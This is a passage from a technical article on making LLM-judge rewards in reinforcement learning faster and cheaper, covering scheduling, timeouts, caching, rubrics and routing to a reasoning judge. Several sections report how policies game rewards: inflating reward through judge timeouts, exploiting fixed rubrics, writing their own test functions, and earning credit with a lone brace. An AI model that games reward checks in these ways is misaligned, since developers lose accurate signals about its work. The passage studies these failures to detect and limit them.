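The first term cannot be less than G + J, because that is how long all the GPUs together need for generation and grading. The second term is always greater than U, because the judge's GPUs do not help with the update. The step is therefore always longer than G + J + U. For example, suppose six GPUs need 100 seconds for generation, 50 for grading and 100 for the update, or 250 in total. With two GPUs reserved for the judge, generation and grading each take 150 seconds and overlap completely, but the update also takes 150, so the step lasts 300 seconds.

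Reserved GPUs can still help if they are additional ones, as in the comparison by Weng and colleagues, or if the developer rents the judge, as Wang and colleagues did. They can also help if running the stages in turn would leave processors idle. Text generation leaves many processors idle while the last long responses finish. Video generation causes much less idle time because a video model typically performs the same number of operations for every video of a given length.

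*StageBreaker* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested overlapping grading with generation for video models, using six RTX PRO 5000 GPUs and judges that write long analyses of the frames. When two GPUs were reserved for the judge and each video was graded as soon as it was ready, each training step took 28–41% longer (0.71 to 0.78 times the speed) than when all six GPUs worked on each stage in turn. In one traced run, the judge's GPUs were idle for 64% of the step, and the other four spent 13% of it waiting for the last scores.

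### Computing the gradient before the scores arrive

Peng and colleagues removed the second of these waits by rearranging the arithmetic of the update. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the parameters, is a sum over rollouts. Leaving clipping aside, each rollout contributes

advantage × (ratio × gradient of the rollout's log-probability)

Only the advantage depends on the judge. The part in brackets depends on the rollout and the current policy, so the trainer can compute it as soon as generation ends. The advantage is a single number, and multiplying by it at the end gives the same result as multiplying by it at the start. The procedure is as follows:

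1. While the judge is still grading, the policy's GPUs compute the bracketed part for each rollout and store it.
2. When all the scores for a group have arrived, the trainer works out the advantages.
3. It multiplies each stored gradient by the advantage of its rollout.
4. It adds up the results and updates the policy.

Clipping complicates the first step because it depends on the sign of the advantage, which isn't known yet. If the limits are 0.8 and 1.2, a part of the rollout with a ratio of 1.3 should count only if the advantage is negative, and a part with a ratio of 0.7 only if it is positive. The trainer therefore stores two gradients for each rollout, one for each sign, and later uses the one that applies.

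Storing two gradients per rollout is practical because Peng and colleagues use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. If all the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model were trained, each gradient would take up 16 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. A single group of eight rollouts, with two gradients each, would need 256 gigabytes, so the method can't be applied directly to full training of large language models.

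RollPacker has a less demanding alternative. When some rollouts are complete, it moves GPUs from generation to training to compute gradients for the finished rollouts. The trainer adds these gradients to a running total and updates the policy only after all the rollouts have been included. This needs no separate storage for each rollout, but the gradients depend on the advantages, so the trainer cannot start on a group until its scores arrive. In a test on mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter policy, this method made the steps with long responses 1.08 times as fast.

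The trainer can also work only so far ahead of the scores. Peng and colleagues split each step's videos into two smaller batches and update the policy after each. The second batch's gradients depend on the parameters produced by the first update, which needs the first batch's scores.

In the run they traced, computing gradients early shortened the step by 22% compared with only reserving GPUs for the judge. In most of their configurations, though, training was still slower than running the stages in turn on all six GPUs, as the calculation above would suggest. To beat that baseline, they also had to compute each video's probability and its gradient in one pass instead of two, and give the judge's GPUs other jobs, such as converting the policy's output into video frames and computing some of the gradients. In the traced run, these GPUs were then busy for 84% of the step, up from 36%.

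With all three changes, training was 1.19 to 1.32 times as fast as running the stages one after another with their default settings, and 1.41 times as fast at best. Peng and colleagues also trained an image model for 500 steps with and without the new schedule, and the reward curves overlapped throughout. That test used a lightweight scorer, but the two schedules are mathematically equivalent, so the result should also hold with a reasoning judge.

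### Sharing a judge between training runs

Another way to use idle judge GPUs is to let several training runs share them. Zhu, Han and colleagues (2026) built a shared scoring service for this in *DistRS*. Because the trainer can't use any score until the whole batch is ready, individual requests can wait as long as they finish before the one that would finish last even without a queue, which Zhu and colleagues call the critical request.

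Suppose three rollouts finish after 60 seconds and a fourth after 300, and grading each takes 20 seconds. Grading every rollout immediately would take three workers, but the update still couldn't start before 320 seconds. A single worker can grade the first three one after another by 120 seconds, then grade the fourth as soon as it finishes, without delaying the update.

DistRS simulates the next batch using the previous batch's arrival and grading times, then finds the smallest number of workers that keeps the extra delay below a set limit. This works because response lengths change slowly from one step to the next, so requests arrive in a similar pattern. Individual grading times are much harder to predict, so DistRS also checks whether a queued request could make the batch late if it ran until its timeout, and adds workers if so. In a test with one training run, this precaution reduced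 the average delay from 14.3 seconds to 2.1. When several runs share the service, DistRS prioritizes requests from the batch it expects to finish first.

With six runs sharing the service, Zhu and colleagues used 3.79 times less GPU time for scoring than a baseline without sharing. The average delay was 0.62 seconds, in training steps that lasted more than 600 seconds. The baseline was generous, giving each run enough workers of its own to avoid any queue. The six runs were copies of one recorded run, started at slightly different times, and real runs would differ more in what they need.

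Their service compiled the GPU programs that the policy wrote and ran them to see if they worked, with no language model as judge. The principle should carry over to language model judges, because the uneven arrival of requests comes mostly from the policy's generation rather than the scorer. The size of the saving may differ, because each worker in DistRS handles one request at a time, while a judge server can write dozens of judgments at once. For a judge, the main benefit of a batch deadline may be that requests can wait until there are enough to process efficiently, with only the last few needing a quick reply. Peng and colleagues similarly found that collecting videos into one larger batch before grading sped up the grading without delaying its completion.

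### Timeouts and default scores

A training system can't wait forever, so it needs a rule for judgments that don't finish. Zhu and colleagues give a negative reward to code that runs past its time limit, and Gao and colleagues give zero. NVIDIA's NeMo Gym example has a default score of 0.5, which would also apply if a judge's reply ran out of tokens before reaching its verdict. These scores enter the advantage like any others, so the policy trains on them.

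Let s be the score that a response would get on average if the judge finished, d the default score, and q the probability that the judge does not finish. The expected reward is then

(1 − q)s + qd = s + q(d − s)

If the default is higher than the score a response deserves, the policy gains reward by making the judge less likely to finish grading. With a default of 0.5, a poor answer that deserves 0.1 averages 0.3 if half of its judgments fail. If the default is lower, good answers that are hard to grade score too low on average. With a default of 0, an answer that deserves 0.9 averages 0.72 if a fifth of its judgments time out, which is less than a plainer answer that always gets 0.75.

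When the whole batch shares one deadline, the longest rollouts are the most likely to miss it because they reach the judge last. A low default score for missed judgments then unintentionally penalizes long answers. Giving each judgment its own time limit, counted from when the judge starts work on it, removes the part of this penalty that comes from arriving late, though a long answer may still take longer to judge.

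RollPacker's time limits for code show how a measure meant to save time can change the goal of training. In one experiment, about 5% of prompts ran into a fixed limit of 30 seconds, which held up the whole step. RollPacker therefore sets the limit for each test at 1.5 times the longest run so far by a correct program, but never below 2 seconds or above 30. This made generation and grading together 1.6 times as fast on average. But if the slowest correct program so far took 4 seconds, the limit is 6, and a correct program that needs 7 gets zero. Because that program never counts as correct, it can't raise the limit for later ones. The policy is therefore learning to write programs that are fast as well as correct, which may not be what the developer wants.

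RollPacker has a related effect because it keeps the first rollouts to finish. With a group size of eight, it starts ten rollouts and discards the two slowest, so in most steps the policy learns from the shorter responses to each prompt. Gao and colleagues report nearly the same validation scores as with ordinary training, which suggests the effect was harmless on their tasks. It could matter more on tasks where good answers tend to be long.

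Weng and colleagues use small programs alongside the judge to check requirements such as word counts. A response fails a check if the program keeps crashing or timing out on it. If a prompt has one such check and the judge would give all 16 rollouts 0.8 on both the rubric and overall quality, then at the start of training, when the three parts of the reward have equal weight, a rollout that passes gets 0.87 and one whose check times out gets 0.53. Their formula multiplies each rollout's difference from the group average by 6, so if one check times out and the other fifteen pass, the timed-out rollout has an advantage of −1.88 and the others have +0.13 each. If a server problem caused the timeout, the update pushes the policy strongly away from a response that was as good as the others.

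Leaving the ungraded rollout out of the update avoids this error, but a bad answer then doesn't receive the negative advantage it would have received. Retrying the judgment is fairer but keeps it on the critical path. These experiments mostly measured speed, so they don't show how often a policy learns to exploit a default score. A developer can monitor this with almost no overhead by recording the share of judgments that fail to finish at each step. If the share rises during training while the load on the judge stays the same, the policy's answers are probably the cause.

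## What can be computed once and reused?

When a judge grades a group of eight rollouts, it reads the same instructions, prompt and rubric eight times, and it may work out eight times what a good answer should contain. Reusing some of this work, unlike overlap, can save compute as well as time.

### Prefix caching

The results that a judge stores in its key–value cache for each token depend only on that token, the text before it and the judge's parameters. If two requests begin with the same text, the server can reuse the first request's results for that text instead of recomputing them, which is called prefix caching. Prefix caching doesn't change the judge's scores, apart from rounding errors, so it gives the policy nothing new to exploit.

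A judge can reuse computation across prompts only for the text they share at the start, because one different word changes the results for everything after it. Bhattarai and colleagues put the source passage and the question first, then the response, then the rubric. The 32 rollouts for each question can therefore share the computation for the passage and the question, but the judge has to process the rubric again for each rollout. Putting the rubric before the response would avoid this.

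Suppose eight rollouts share a prefix of 1,500 tokens, each response is 2,000 tokens long, and the judge writes 1,000 tokens about each. The judge reads 28,000 tokens for the group without caching and 17,500 with it, because caching lets it read the prefix only once. The table shows the effect for the 8-billion-parameter judge and A100 processor from the earlier examples. It uses Wan and colleagues' prices for a model of about this size: $0.04 per million tokens read and $0.20 per million written, with cached tokens free.

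| Measure | Without caching | With caching | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens read for the group | 28,000 | 17,500 | 38% |
| Operations for the group | 576 trillion | 408 trillion | 29% |
| Price of 1,000 groups | $2.72 | $2.30 | 15% |
| Time to grade all eight together | 11.8 s | 11.3 s | 5% |
| Time to grade one rollout alone | 8.5 s | 8.4 s | 1% |

For a reasoning judge, caching removes more than a third of the reading but only a twentieth of the grading time, because nearly all the time goes into writing. The last rollout of a step gets its score less than a tenth of a second sooner. If the judge wrote only a score, caching would cut the time to grade the group by 37%, from about 1.4 seconds to 0.9.

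*Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang et al., 2026) uses prefix caching with its Thinking Reward Model, a 9-billion-parameter judge of generated and edited images. The instructions, which set out the grading procedure and output format, are the same for every image in a given task, so the server can process them once and reuse the result. It must still process the rest of the input and generate the judge's full response each time. For a generated image, the judge typically writes a checklist of 8 to 14 points, marks each one as passed or failed, summarizes the results and gives a score from 0 to 10.

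Reusing a shared prompt prefix saves far more when one response needs many short calls. In the earlier example, scoring seven criteria separately took 18,550 tokens per rollout. If the response comes first in the prompt and the criterion last, the server reads the 2,500 shared tokens once, and the total falls to about 3,550 tokens plus the text of the criteria. The opposite order is best for a single call that covers the whole rubric.

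Judges that work in several rounds also benefit from reuse. In the system built by Wan and colleagues, the judge asks questions and adds the answers to its context, so each request begins with the whole of the previous one. Their server logs show that the server needs to read only the new tokens. If a context grows evenly from 5,000 to 12,000 tokens over eight requests, the server reads 12,000 tokens in total instead of 68,000.

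Cached text can become unusable before it is needed again. *Cache-Aware Prompt Compression* (2026) tested a hosted service that kept cached text for five minutes, which is shorter than the training steps that Weng and colleagues timed. With such a service, a slow rollout may finish after its group's prefix has expired. Developers who run their own judge can keep the cache longer if they have the memory and the judge's parameters stay fixed. If the policy also serves as the judge, every update makes the cache useless.

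### Writing the criteria in advance

Before training starts, a strong model can write down what a good answer to each prompt needs, and a cheaper model can then use those criteria to judge answers during training. Weng and colleagues had GPT-5 write a weighted rubric for each prompt from the prompt alone, and used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the judge. Bhattarai and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b write the rubrics for their smaller judge. They point out that a developer pays for the rubrics once but pays for judging at every step.

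How much reusing rubrics saves depends on how often training uses each one. Weng and colleagues trained on about 13,000 prompts for about 800 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt. Each rubric therefore served about 32 rollouts per run, and they could use it again for their other policies.

Work that is done only once can still take a lot of compute. When Weng and colleagues used an open model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, to write rubrics for 1,865 prompts, it took about 6 hours on 16 H800 GPUs. That is about 96 GPU-hours, or three GPU-minutes per rubric. At that rate, all 13,000 prompts would take about 670 GPU-hours, as much as they used to train a 7-billion-parameter policy (not counting the judge). GPT-5 wrote rubrics for the same 1,865 prompts through OpenAI's API in about 10 minutes, but Weng and colleagues warn that this is not a controlled comparison, since the hardware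 behind the API is unknown.

Because of this expense, they tested the open model's rubrics only on fixed benchmarks. With these rubrics, accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 77.0% to 75.0% when the score came only from the rubric, and from 85.1% to 84.5% with the full reward.

A rubric saves compute only if it allows a smaller judge or less reasoning, because the rubric itself adds text to read and often extra calls. The full reward in Weng and colleagues' work also includes an overall score and checking programs. It raised the faster Qwen3-30B-A3B from 66.3% to 78.1% on RewardBench 2, close to the 80.0% that the slower judge reached without it. Weng and colleagues also turned off written reasoning for the least important criteria and saw no noticeable loss in preliminary trials.

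Checking programs need no judge calls during training. To build them, one model pass extracts requirements of a few fixed types, such as word counts and required phrases, and a second turns them into short Python programs. Weng and colleagues tested the effect on 100 prompts for which some responses met more of these requirements than others. The top-ranked response met every requirement in 48.0% of gradings without the programs and 69.5% with them. In reinforcement learning, adding the programs to the other two parts of the reward raised a policy's average score on three benchmarks from 47.8 to 49.9.

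*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) likewise gives exact checks priority over model judgments, so the policy has less room to exploit the reward. But an exact program can still check the wrong thing. Weng and colleagues run each new program once on a test response and have the model rewrite it if it fails. This catches crashes but not miscounts, and a miscount affects every rollout for that prompt.

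Checks can also go out of date. Wan and colleagues give the example of a task that asks for a company's chief executive, where the stored answer becomes wrong when the company appoints a new one. They also reviewed 71 agent runs on which a fixed rule and a strong judge disagreed. A person who did not know which of the two had given each verdict sided with the judge 48 times.

### Storing scores

A server could also store each finished score and return it when the same answer comes up again. The judge would then not have to read the answer or write its reasoning again, but long answers almost never repeat. If the policy gives every token of an answer a probability of 90%, the chance of sampling that answer again is less than 1 in 10⁹¹ for a 2,000-token answer, compared with 59% for a five-token answer.

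Stored scores are most useful for short answers. Labiad and colleagues' experiment called the judge 1,024 times per problem to compare extracted answers with the known answer. If the attempts produced only 40 different answers, stored verdicts could replace 984 of those calls.

Accepting near-identical answers would produce more matches, but also new errors. In the RM-Bench example about Schrödinger's cat, the correct sentence and a wrong one differ by one word. If the server treated them as the same answer, the wrong one could get the correct one's score. The policy could then learn to write false statements that closely resemble highly rated true ones.

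Reusing a score is risky even for an exact match, because judges are inconsistent. For each of 100 test prompts, Weng and colleagues graded the same 16 responses ten times. The advantage of a response changed sign 18.6% of the time without the checking programs and 11.8% of the time with them. A single stored score may therefore push the policy in the wrong direction.

If the judge scores an answer afresh each time it recurs, the random errors average out, whereas a stored score repeats the same error. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) uses repeated calls to reduce this noise and treats the spread of the scores as a sign of uncertainty. Storing one score gives up both benefits. A developer could instead grade each new answer four times and store the average, which halves the typical random error but leaves any consistent bias in place.

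Training can also amplify a stored error. If the stored score for a bad answer is too high, the update makes that answer more likely, and it earns the same undeserved reward each time it appears. Judging it again might have corrected the mistake. If the stored score for a good answer is too low, the answer becomes rarer, and training provides no way to detect the error.

If a server stores default scores from failed judge calls, a brief fault could distort the reward for the rest of the run. During the work for *Cache-Aware Prompt Compression*, for example, judge calls hit a provider's rate limit and silently returned a default score of 0.5.

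### Fixed criteria as a target

The criteria have to stay the same within a group. Suppose two medical answers both cite evidence and both omit side effects. If the judge grades the first only on evidence and the second only on side effects, they score 1 and 0 although they are equally good. A shared rubric prevents this. But if the rubric stays fixed for the whole run, a policy that finds a shortcut for satisfying a criterion such as "well-organized" can collect those points at every later step, on every prompt whose rubric includes that criterion.

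In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the harm from training on fixed rubrics. They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on separate benchmarks, using both that judge and a gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the medical run with an 8-billion-parameter policy, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%. In the science run, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

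The remedy is to leave out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria when computing the reward. All rollouts in a group keep the same criteria, and the selection changes at every step. An answer that relies on one criterion then earns that criterion's points only some of the time. The judge still grades the full rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra calls and works with prefix caching.

With half the criteria left out, the average gold score over steps 400 to 600 was 30.1% instead of 28.2% in the medical run, and 57.4% instead of 50.4% in the science run. Scores still declined, but by less. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have given 67.5%, higher than either science average, but finding the peak requires regular tests with a gold judge that costs at least 20 times as much per token.

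A better judge cannot fix a rubric that rewards the wrong things. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case from Mahmoud and colleagues in which 90.2% of the rubric weight went to things an answer should include. Training made the policy's answers more complete but also wordier and less accurate. A judge with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%.

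An overall score that does not depend on the rubric should help limit overoptimization. Weng and colleagues include one but steadily reduce its weight to zero over 800 steps, because they expect it to be most useful early on. That removes the safeguard late in training, when overoptimization is most likely.

Another option is to change the rubrics during training. *DR Tulu* (2025) does this for a model that carries out research tasks, arguing that static rubrics do not adapt when the policy explores new evidence or behavior. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), the method adds negative rules when it detects new forms of reward hacking. *RubricArmor* (2026) objects that such updates respond only to behavior the policy has already produced and make rubric writing part of the training loop.

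The Thinking Reward Model writes new criteria for every image. In an image-editing run, the spread of its scores within a group fell by 15% over 300 steps, compared with 51% for EditScore-72B, which uses fixed criteria. A wider spread gives the policy more to learn from, but the models trained with the two judges did about equally well on benchmarks. EditScore-72B is also larger and was trained differently, so the criteria may not explain the difference in spread.

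Refreshing rubrics need not take very much compute or time. In the runs by Weng and colleagues, each prompt came up about twice, so rewriting its rubric every time would only double the number of rubrics. With the open model, writing 32 rubrics would take about 370 seconds on 16 additional GPUs, less than the 449 seconds of a training step with the slower judge. If the new criteria depend only on earlier rollouts, this work can run alongside training without delaying it. If they depend on the current group of rollouts, the judge cannot start grading until the whole group is finished and the new rubric is ready.

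## Can the expensive judge be called for only some rollouts?

Caching and stored rubrics reduce the compute each judge call uses, but a developer can also make fewer calls. In routing, a scorer that uses little compute grades most rollouts and a reasoning judge grades the rest. Choosing which rollouts to send to the judge is difficult because the system has to decide before it has the judge's verdict.

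### Sending unfamiliar pairs to the judge

Xu and colleagues route pairs of rollouts. Their cheap scorer is a relative of the scalar reward model, built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It reads a prompt with two responses and outputs the predicted difference in their scores, along with a measure of how unfamiliar the pair is. In training, each prompt has a group of four rollouts, which make six pairs. The system then works as follows:

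1. The cheap model reads each pair in both orders, and the system combines the two results to cancel out position bias.
2. If the pair's unfamiliarity is below a threshold, the system uses the cheap model's predicted difference.
3. If it is above the threshold, DeepSeek-R1 reasons about the pair and names a winner or a tie. The system converts this verdict to a difference of +2, −2 or 0.
4. The advantage of each rollout is its average difference from the other three.

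Suppose the cheap model predicts that rollout A beats B by 0.6, C by 0.3 and D by 0.9. The advantage of A is 0.6. If the pair of A and D is unfamiliar, and DeepSeek-R1 is called and ranks D higher, the 0.9 becomes −2 and the advantage of A falls to −0.37, so a single judge call reverses the direction of the update for A.

The measure of unfamiliarity comes from a method called the spectral-normalized Gaussian process. After training the cheap model, Xu and colleagues run it over the training pairs once more and record which combinations of its internal features those pairs cover, in a matrix Σ. For a new pair with features φ, the unfamiliarity is

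u = √(1 + λφᵀΣφ)

where λ is a constant. The value is close to 1 if many training pairs had similar features, and it grows as the new pair's features move away from them. The thresholds in the experiments lie between 1.2 and 1.45. Computing u takes no extra model and no extra reading pass.

Xu and colleagues argue against the more obvious rule of sending the judge pairs that the weaker model scores as nearly equal, because a near-tie often means that the two responses are about equally good. People would disagree about such a pair too, and a stronger judge can't remove that disagreement. Unfamiliarity, by contrast, comes from gaps in the weaker model's training data, which a judge with broader knowledge may be able to fill. Sending near-ties is also risky in practice because, if the judge names a winner, the system replaces a small score difference with a difference of 2.

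They use a pairwise model because uncertainty is hard to define for a scalar one. Only the differences between a scalar model's scores matter, so two scalar models can give the same response different scores and still rank the responses identically.

### How much routing gained

Xu and colleagues first tested the router on fixed pairs from RewardBench. For comparison, they sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to DeepSeek-R1.

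| Share of pairs judged | Accuracy, unfamiliar pairs | Accuracy, random pairs | Time, unfamiliar pairs | Time, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 s | 107 s |
| 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% | 156 s | 149 s |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 s | 208 s |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 540 s | 361 s |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 s | 541 s |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 s | 1,113 s |

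With 42.5% of the calls, routing by unfamiliarity achieved 86% of the accuracy gain from judging every pair, while random routing achieved 36%. The unfamiliar pairs took DeepSeek-R1 longer to judge, which suggests that they were harder, but routing by unfamiliarity still needed less time to reach similar accuracy. It reached 89.2% in 245 seconds, while random routing took 541 seconds to reach 89.1%.

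The times are less informative about other setups because DeepSeek-R1 ran on a remote service that accepted 200 requests a minute. At that rate, 1,270 calls take at least 381 seconds, so the limit probably explains most of the 502 seconds that judging added.

In the training experiment, the policy also started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Xu and colleagues measured its win rate against an older GPT-4 model on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, with GPT-4.1 choosing the winners. The win rate was 24.5% before training and 28.1% after training with the cheap model alone. It was 29.8% when DeepSeek-R1 judged 18.3% of the pairs during training, and 28.5% when DeepSeek-R1 judged a randomly chosen 17.5%.

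These differences are small compared with the benchmark's uncertainty. The 95% intervals extend about two points on either side and overlap for all three trained policies. They leave out variation between training runs, because each setting was run only once. Random routing of 6.4% of the pairs gave 26.5%, lower than using no judge at all, which is a sign of noise. Xu and colleagues did not train a policy with every pair judged, so nobody knows how much of the full benefit routing kept.

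The training also lasted only 76 updates, using each of 19,456 prompts once in batches of 256. In the medical run by Yang and colleagues, quality as scored by the gold judge did not start to fall until about step 240, so 76 updates may be too few to reveal overoptimization.

That run made 21,363 calls to the reasoning judge for about 78,000 rollouts, or 0.27 calls per rollout. This figure rises with group size. A group of 16 rollouts has 120 pairs, and at the same routing rate it would need 22 calls, or 1.4 per rollout. Scoring every rollout individually with the judge would take fewer calls. A developer with large groups would have to route individual rollouts or limit the number of pairs.

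Routing also reduces waiting time less than it reduces compute if the judge can keep up with the rollouts. The last rollout in a group of four belongs to three pairs. If each pair has an 18.3% chance of going to the judge, independently of the others, there is a 45% chance that at least one does. The update then has to wait for a complete judgment, just as it would if the judge graded every pair. Routing helps much more when the judge can't keep up. At a limit of 200 requests a minute, judging all 1,536 pairs in a batch would take at least 7.7 minutes, compared with about 1.4 minutes for the 18% that the router selects. Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold during training to keep the number of requests within such a limit.

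### Cheap checks first

If part of an answer has a definite result, a program can check it before any model does. *TinyV* (2025) sends a mathematics answer to a small language model only after a rule-based program has rejected it, because the program's acceptances are reliable but many of its rejections are mistaken. In one large dataset, 38.5% of the answers that one such program marked wrong were correct. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) gives the example of a program that rejects "180 minutes" because the stored answer is "3 hours".

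Software tests tend to make the opposite error and pass bad code. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the policy could pass a programming exercise by writing its own test function, which the grader then ran. In that setting, only the passes need a second look. A check that uses little compute saves judge calls only for the kind of verdict it gets right.

The second-stage judge can introduce its own errors. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested small judges that compare an answer with a reference solution. One of them accepted a lone opening brace as correct on 63% of problems. A rule-based program would reject the brace, but if every rejection goes to such a judge, the brace can still earn a reward.

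Checks that take little compute also identify groups in which the judge can't affect the update. Suppose a rollout gets the judge's score if it passes a check and zero if it fails. If all eight rollouts in a group fail, every advantage is zero regardless of the judge's scores. If exactly one passes and gets a score of x, the formula that divides by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, for any positive x, so scoring that rollout's quality in detail doesn't change the update.

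However, skipping the judge altogether on a lone pass is risky. In a group of eight, a lone pass gets an advantage of 2.65, the largest possible, so if the pass is false, the update reinforces it as strongly as it can. The pass still needs to be checked for whether it is genuine, even though the quality of the answer doesn't need to be graded.

### Reasoning only where it helps

A router can also choose whether the same judge writes out its reasoning or gives a verdict directly. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3 judges with and without written reasoning on three benchmarks. Reasoning helped most on mathematics and code. On safety and knowledge questions it helped little and sometimes reduced accuracy, in some cases because the judge brought in irrelevant considerations. Judges used 3.4 to 11.2 times as many tokens with reasoning as without it, depending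 on the dataset.

They then trained a small network to choose the mode for each pair, with a limit on the average cost. On pairs similar to its training data, the network matched or beat the accuracy of reasoning on every pair, at about half the cost. On the three benchmarks, with a limit of four times the answer-only cost, the 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 90.0%, compared with 88.9% for the best competing router.

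A router may be used on data that differs from its training data, so Zhang and colleagues give extra weight in training to examples on which the router chose badly or used a lot of compute. This prepares it for a different mixture of the same examples, but a policy in training can produce responses unlike any of them. Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy with their router.

A simpler rule is to fix the mode by task type, with reasoning for mathematics and code and direct scores for the rest. This probably saves less, but the policy can't influence the choice, which depends only on the prompt. It also means one scorer grades the whole group. A router that works pair by pair can mix two scorers in one group, and a difference in their scales then looks like a difference in quality. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (2025) describes an earlier method, LASER, that avoids this by choosing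 one reward model for each batch.

*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the judge's confidence to determine when it reasons. The judge first names the better response in a single token. It then reasons only if the probabilities of the two options are close and too much probability falls on irrelevant tokens. Both modes use the same prompt, so the server doesn't have to process it twice. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 84.3% on three benchmarks, compared with 84.2% when it always reasoned and 77.6% when it never did.

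This rule uses near-ties, which Xu and colleagues avoid, and it lost almost no accuracy. But it saved only 22.5% of the tokens on average. The saving was 39% on RewardBench and 6% on the much harder JudgeBench, so it could shrink during training if the policy's rollouts become harder to tell apart.

### Confident errors that bypass the judge

With all of these routers, a bad response never reaches the judge if the lightweight scorer gives it a high score and the router doesn't flag that score as doubtful. The policy then gets the full reward and learns to write more responses like it.

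Xu and colleagues' results on RM-Bench show how common such errors can be. When DeepSeek-R1 judged 44.1% of the pairs, accuracy on the hard part was 65.3%, compared with 78.9% when it judged all of them. So in at least 13.6% of the hard pairs, the router accepted a wrong choice by the cheap model that the judge would have corrected. On the easy part, the gap was only 0.4 points. The errors that bypass the judge are therefore concentrated in pairs where the wrong response has the more attractive style, and a policy can easily learn to produce that style.

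Routing unfamiliar responses to the judge offers some protection against a policy that exploits the cheap model. As the policy does so, its responses may become less like the cheap model's training data, and more of them should then go to the judge. A router that relies on the cheap model's confidence won't send these responses to the judge if the model is confident about them. But routing by unfamiliarity won't catch an exploit that resembles the training data, such as a well-formatted answer with one false statement.

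Xu and colleagues did not measure whether confident errors spread during training, and no published experiment with a reasoning judge appears to have done so. The evidence comes from related settings.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found that the type of reward error matters more than the number of errors. It trained a small model on school mathematics. Reversing a random 10% of the rewards did no measurable harm, and the two runs kept 91% and 106% of the gain from exact grading. Rewarding only the correct format kept 30% and 16%. A low-compute scorer's confident errors are more like the format reward than like random reversals, because the scorer repeats them whenever the same feature appears.

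Whether a policy finds a judge's error also depends on how often the policy happens to write answers that trigger it. Lyu and colleagues multiplied the rate at which the starting policy wrote each kind of fake answer by the rate at which the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs in which the policy exploited the judge, it first exploited the kind with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted which kind came first in 6 of the 12. The number of steps before exploitation began was roughly inversely proportional to the product.

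Suppose the same relation holds under routing, and the judge rejects every fake answer it grades, so those answers earn no reward. Sending a random 18% of responses to the judge then cuts the product by 18%, so exploitation begins about 22% later. If the router instead classifies 90% of the fakes as unfamiliar and sends them to the judge, exploitation takes ten times as long to begin, but if it classifies them all as familiar, there is no delay.

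Lyu and colleagues had to add fake answers to the policy's earlier training to see these effects. Without that addition, the policy almost never wrote such answers, and no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. Confident errors may therefore do no harm in a short run if the policy rarely produces the responses that trigger them. Attractive style is a greater concern because ordinary policies produce it all the time.

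A cheap judge may miss more errors as the policy improves. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, had GPT-4o mini check math solutions without the correct answers. It accepted 12% of the wrong solutions from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion. On harder problems, GPT-4.1 accepted far fewer wrong solutions than GPT-4o mini, but it rejected 46% of all solutions when only 39% were wrong. A router that sent every rejected solution to the expensive judge would then send it nearly half of the work.

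In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical, legal and financial tasks with a range of judges. Policies trained with the inexpensive Gemma 4 26B scored, on average, within one point of those trained with the best judge in each comparison. When a judge like that is available, sending some rollouts to a more expensive one adds little.

### Judging a random sample as well

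The usual way to look for confident errors is to send the judge a random sample of the responses that the router would have left to the low-compute scorer. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) give a theoretical reason for this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, showing that what a trainer observes during ordinary training is not generally enough to detect the errors a scorer accepts. Rajput and colleagues saw this in practice when they repeatedly fine-tuned a model on corrections. The checker's measured error rate stayed near 3% while the true rate rose from 14% to as much as 32%.

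Sending the judge a small random sample of the pairs left to the cheap model is enough to detect a widespread problem. In the training run by Xu and colleagues, the router left about 1,260 pairs per batch to the cheap model. Judging a random 31 of them would add 11% to the number of judge calls and give the developer 310 verdicts after ten batches. If the cheap model disagreed with the judge on 10% of these pairs, the standard error of that rate would be about 1.7 percentage points, so a later rise to 20% would be obvious.

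Rarer exploits are harder to notice. In the main runs by Lyu and colleagues, the rarest fake answer that a policy later exploited initially earned about two rewards per 256 responses. At that rate, 310 random pairs would contain about five examples. So few examples barely change the average, so someone has to read the cases where the judge and the lower-compute scorer disagree.

Correcting a policy that cheats takes many more judge calls than detecting the cheating. Li and colleagues tested this with programming exercises, starting from a policy that cheated in about a quarter of its rollouts. A pass earned a reward of 3.5, and an ordinary failure earned 0.5. A strict set of tests checked a random third of the passes, and those caught cheating earned −2.5 instead. After 40 steps, the policy was cheating in 46% to 56% of its rollouts, about as often as with no strict checks.

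This is probably because cheating still earned more reward on average than failing honestly. A cheat had a two-thirds chance of earning 3.5 and a one-third chance of earning −2.5, which averages about 1.5. With this penalty, the trainer would have to check half of the passes to make the two equal.

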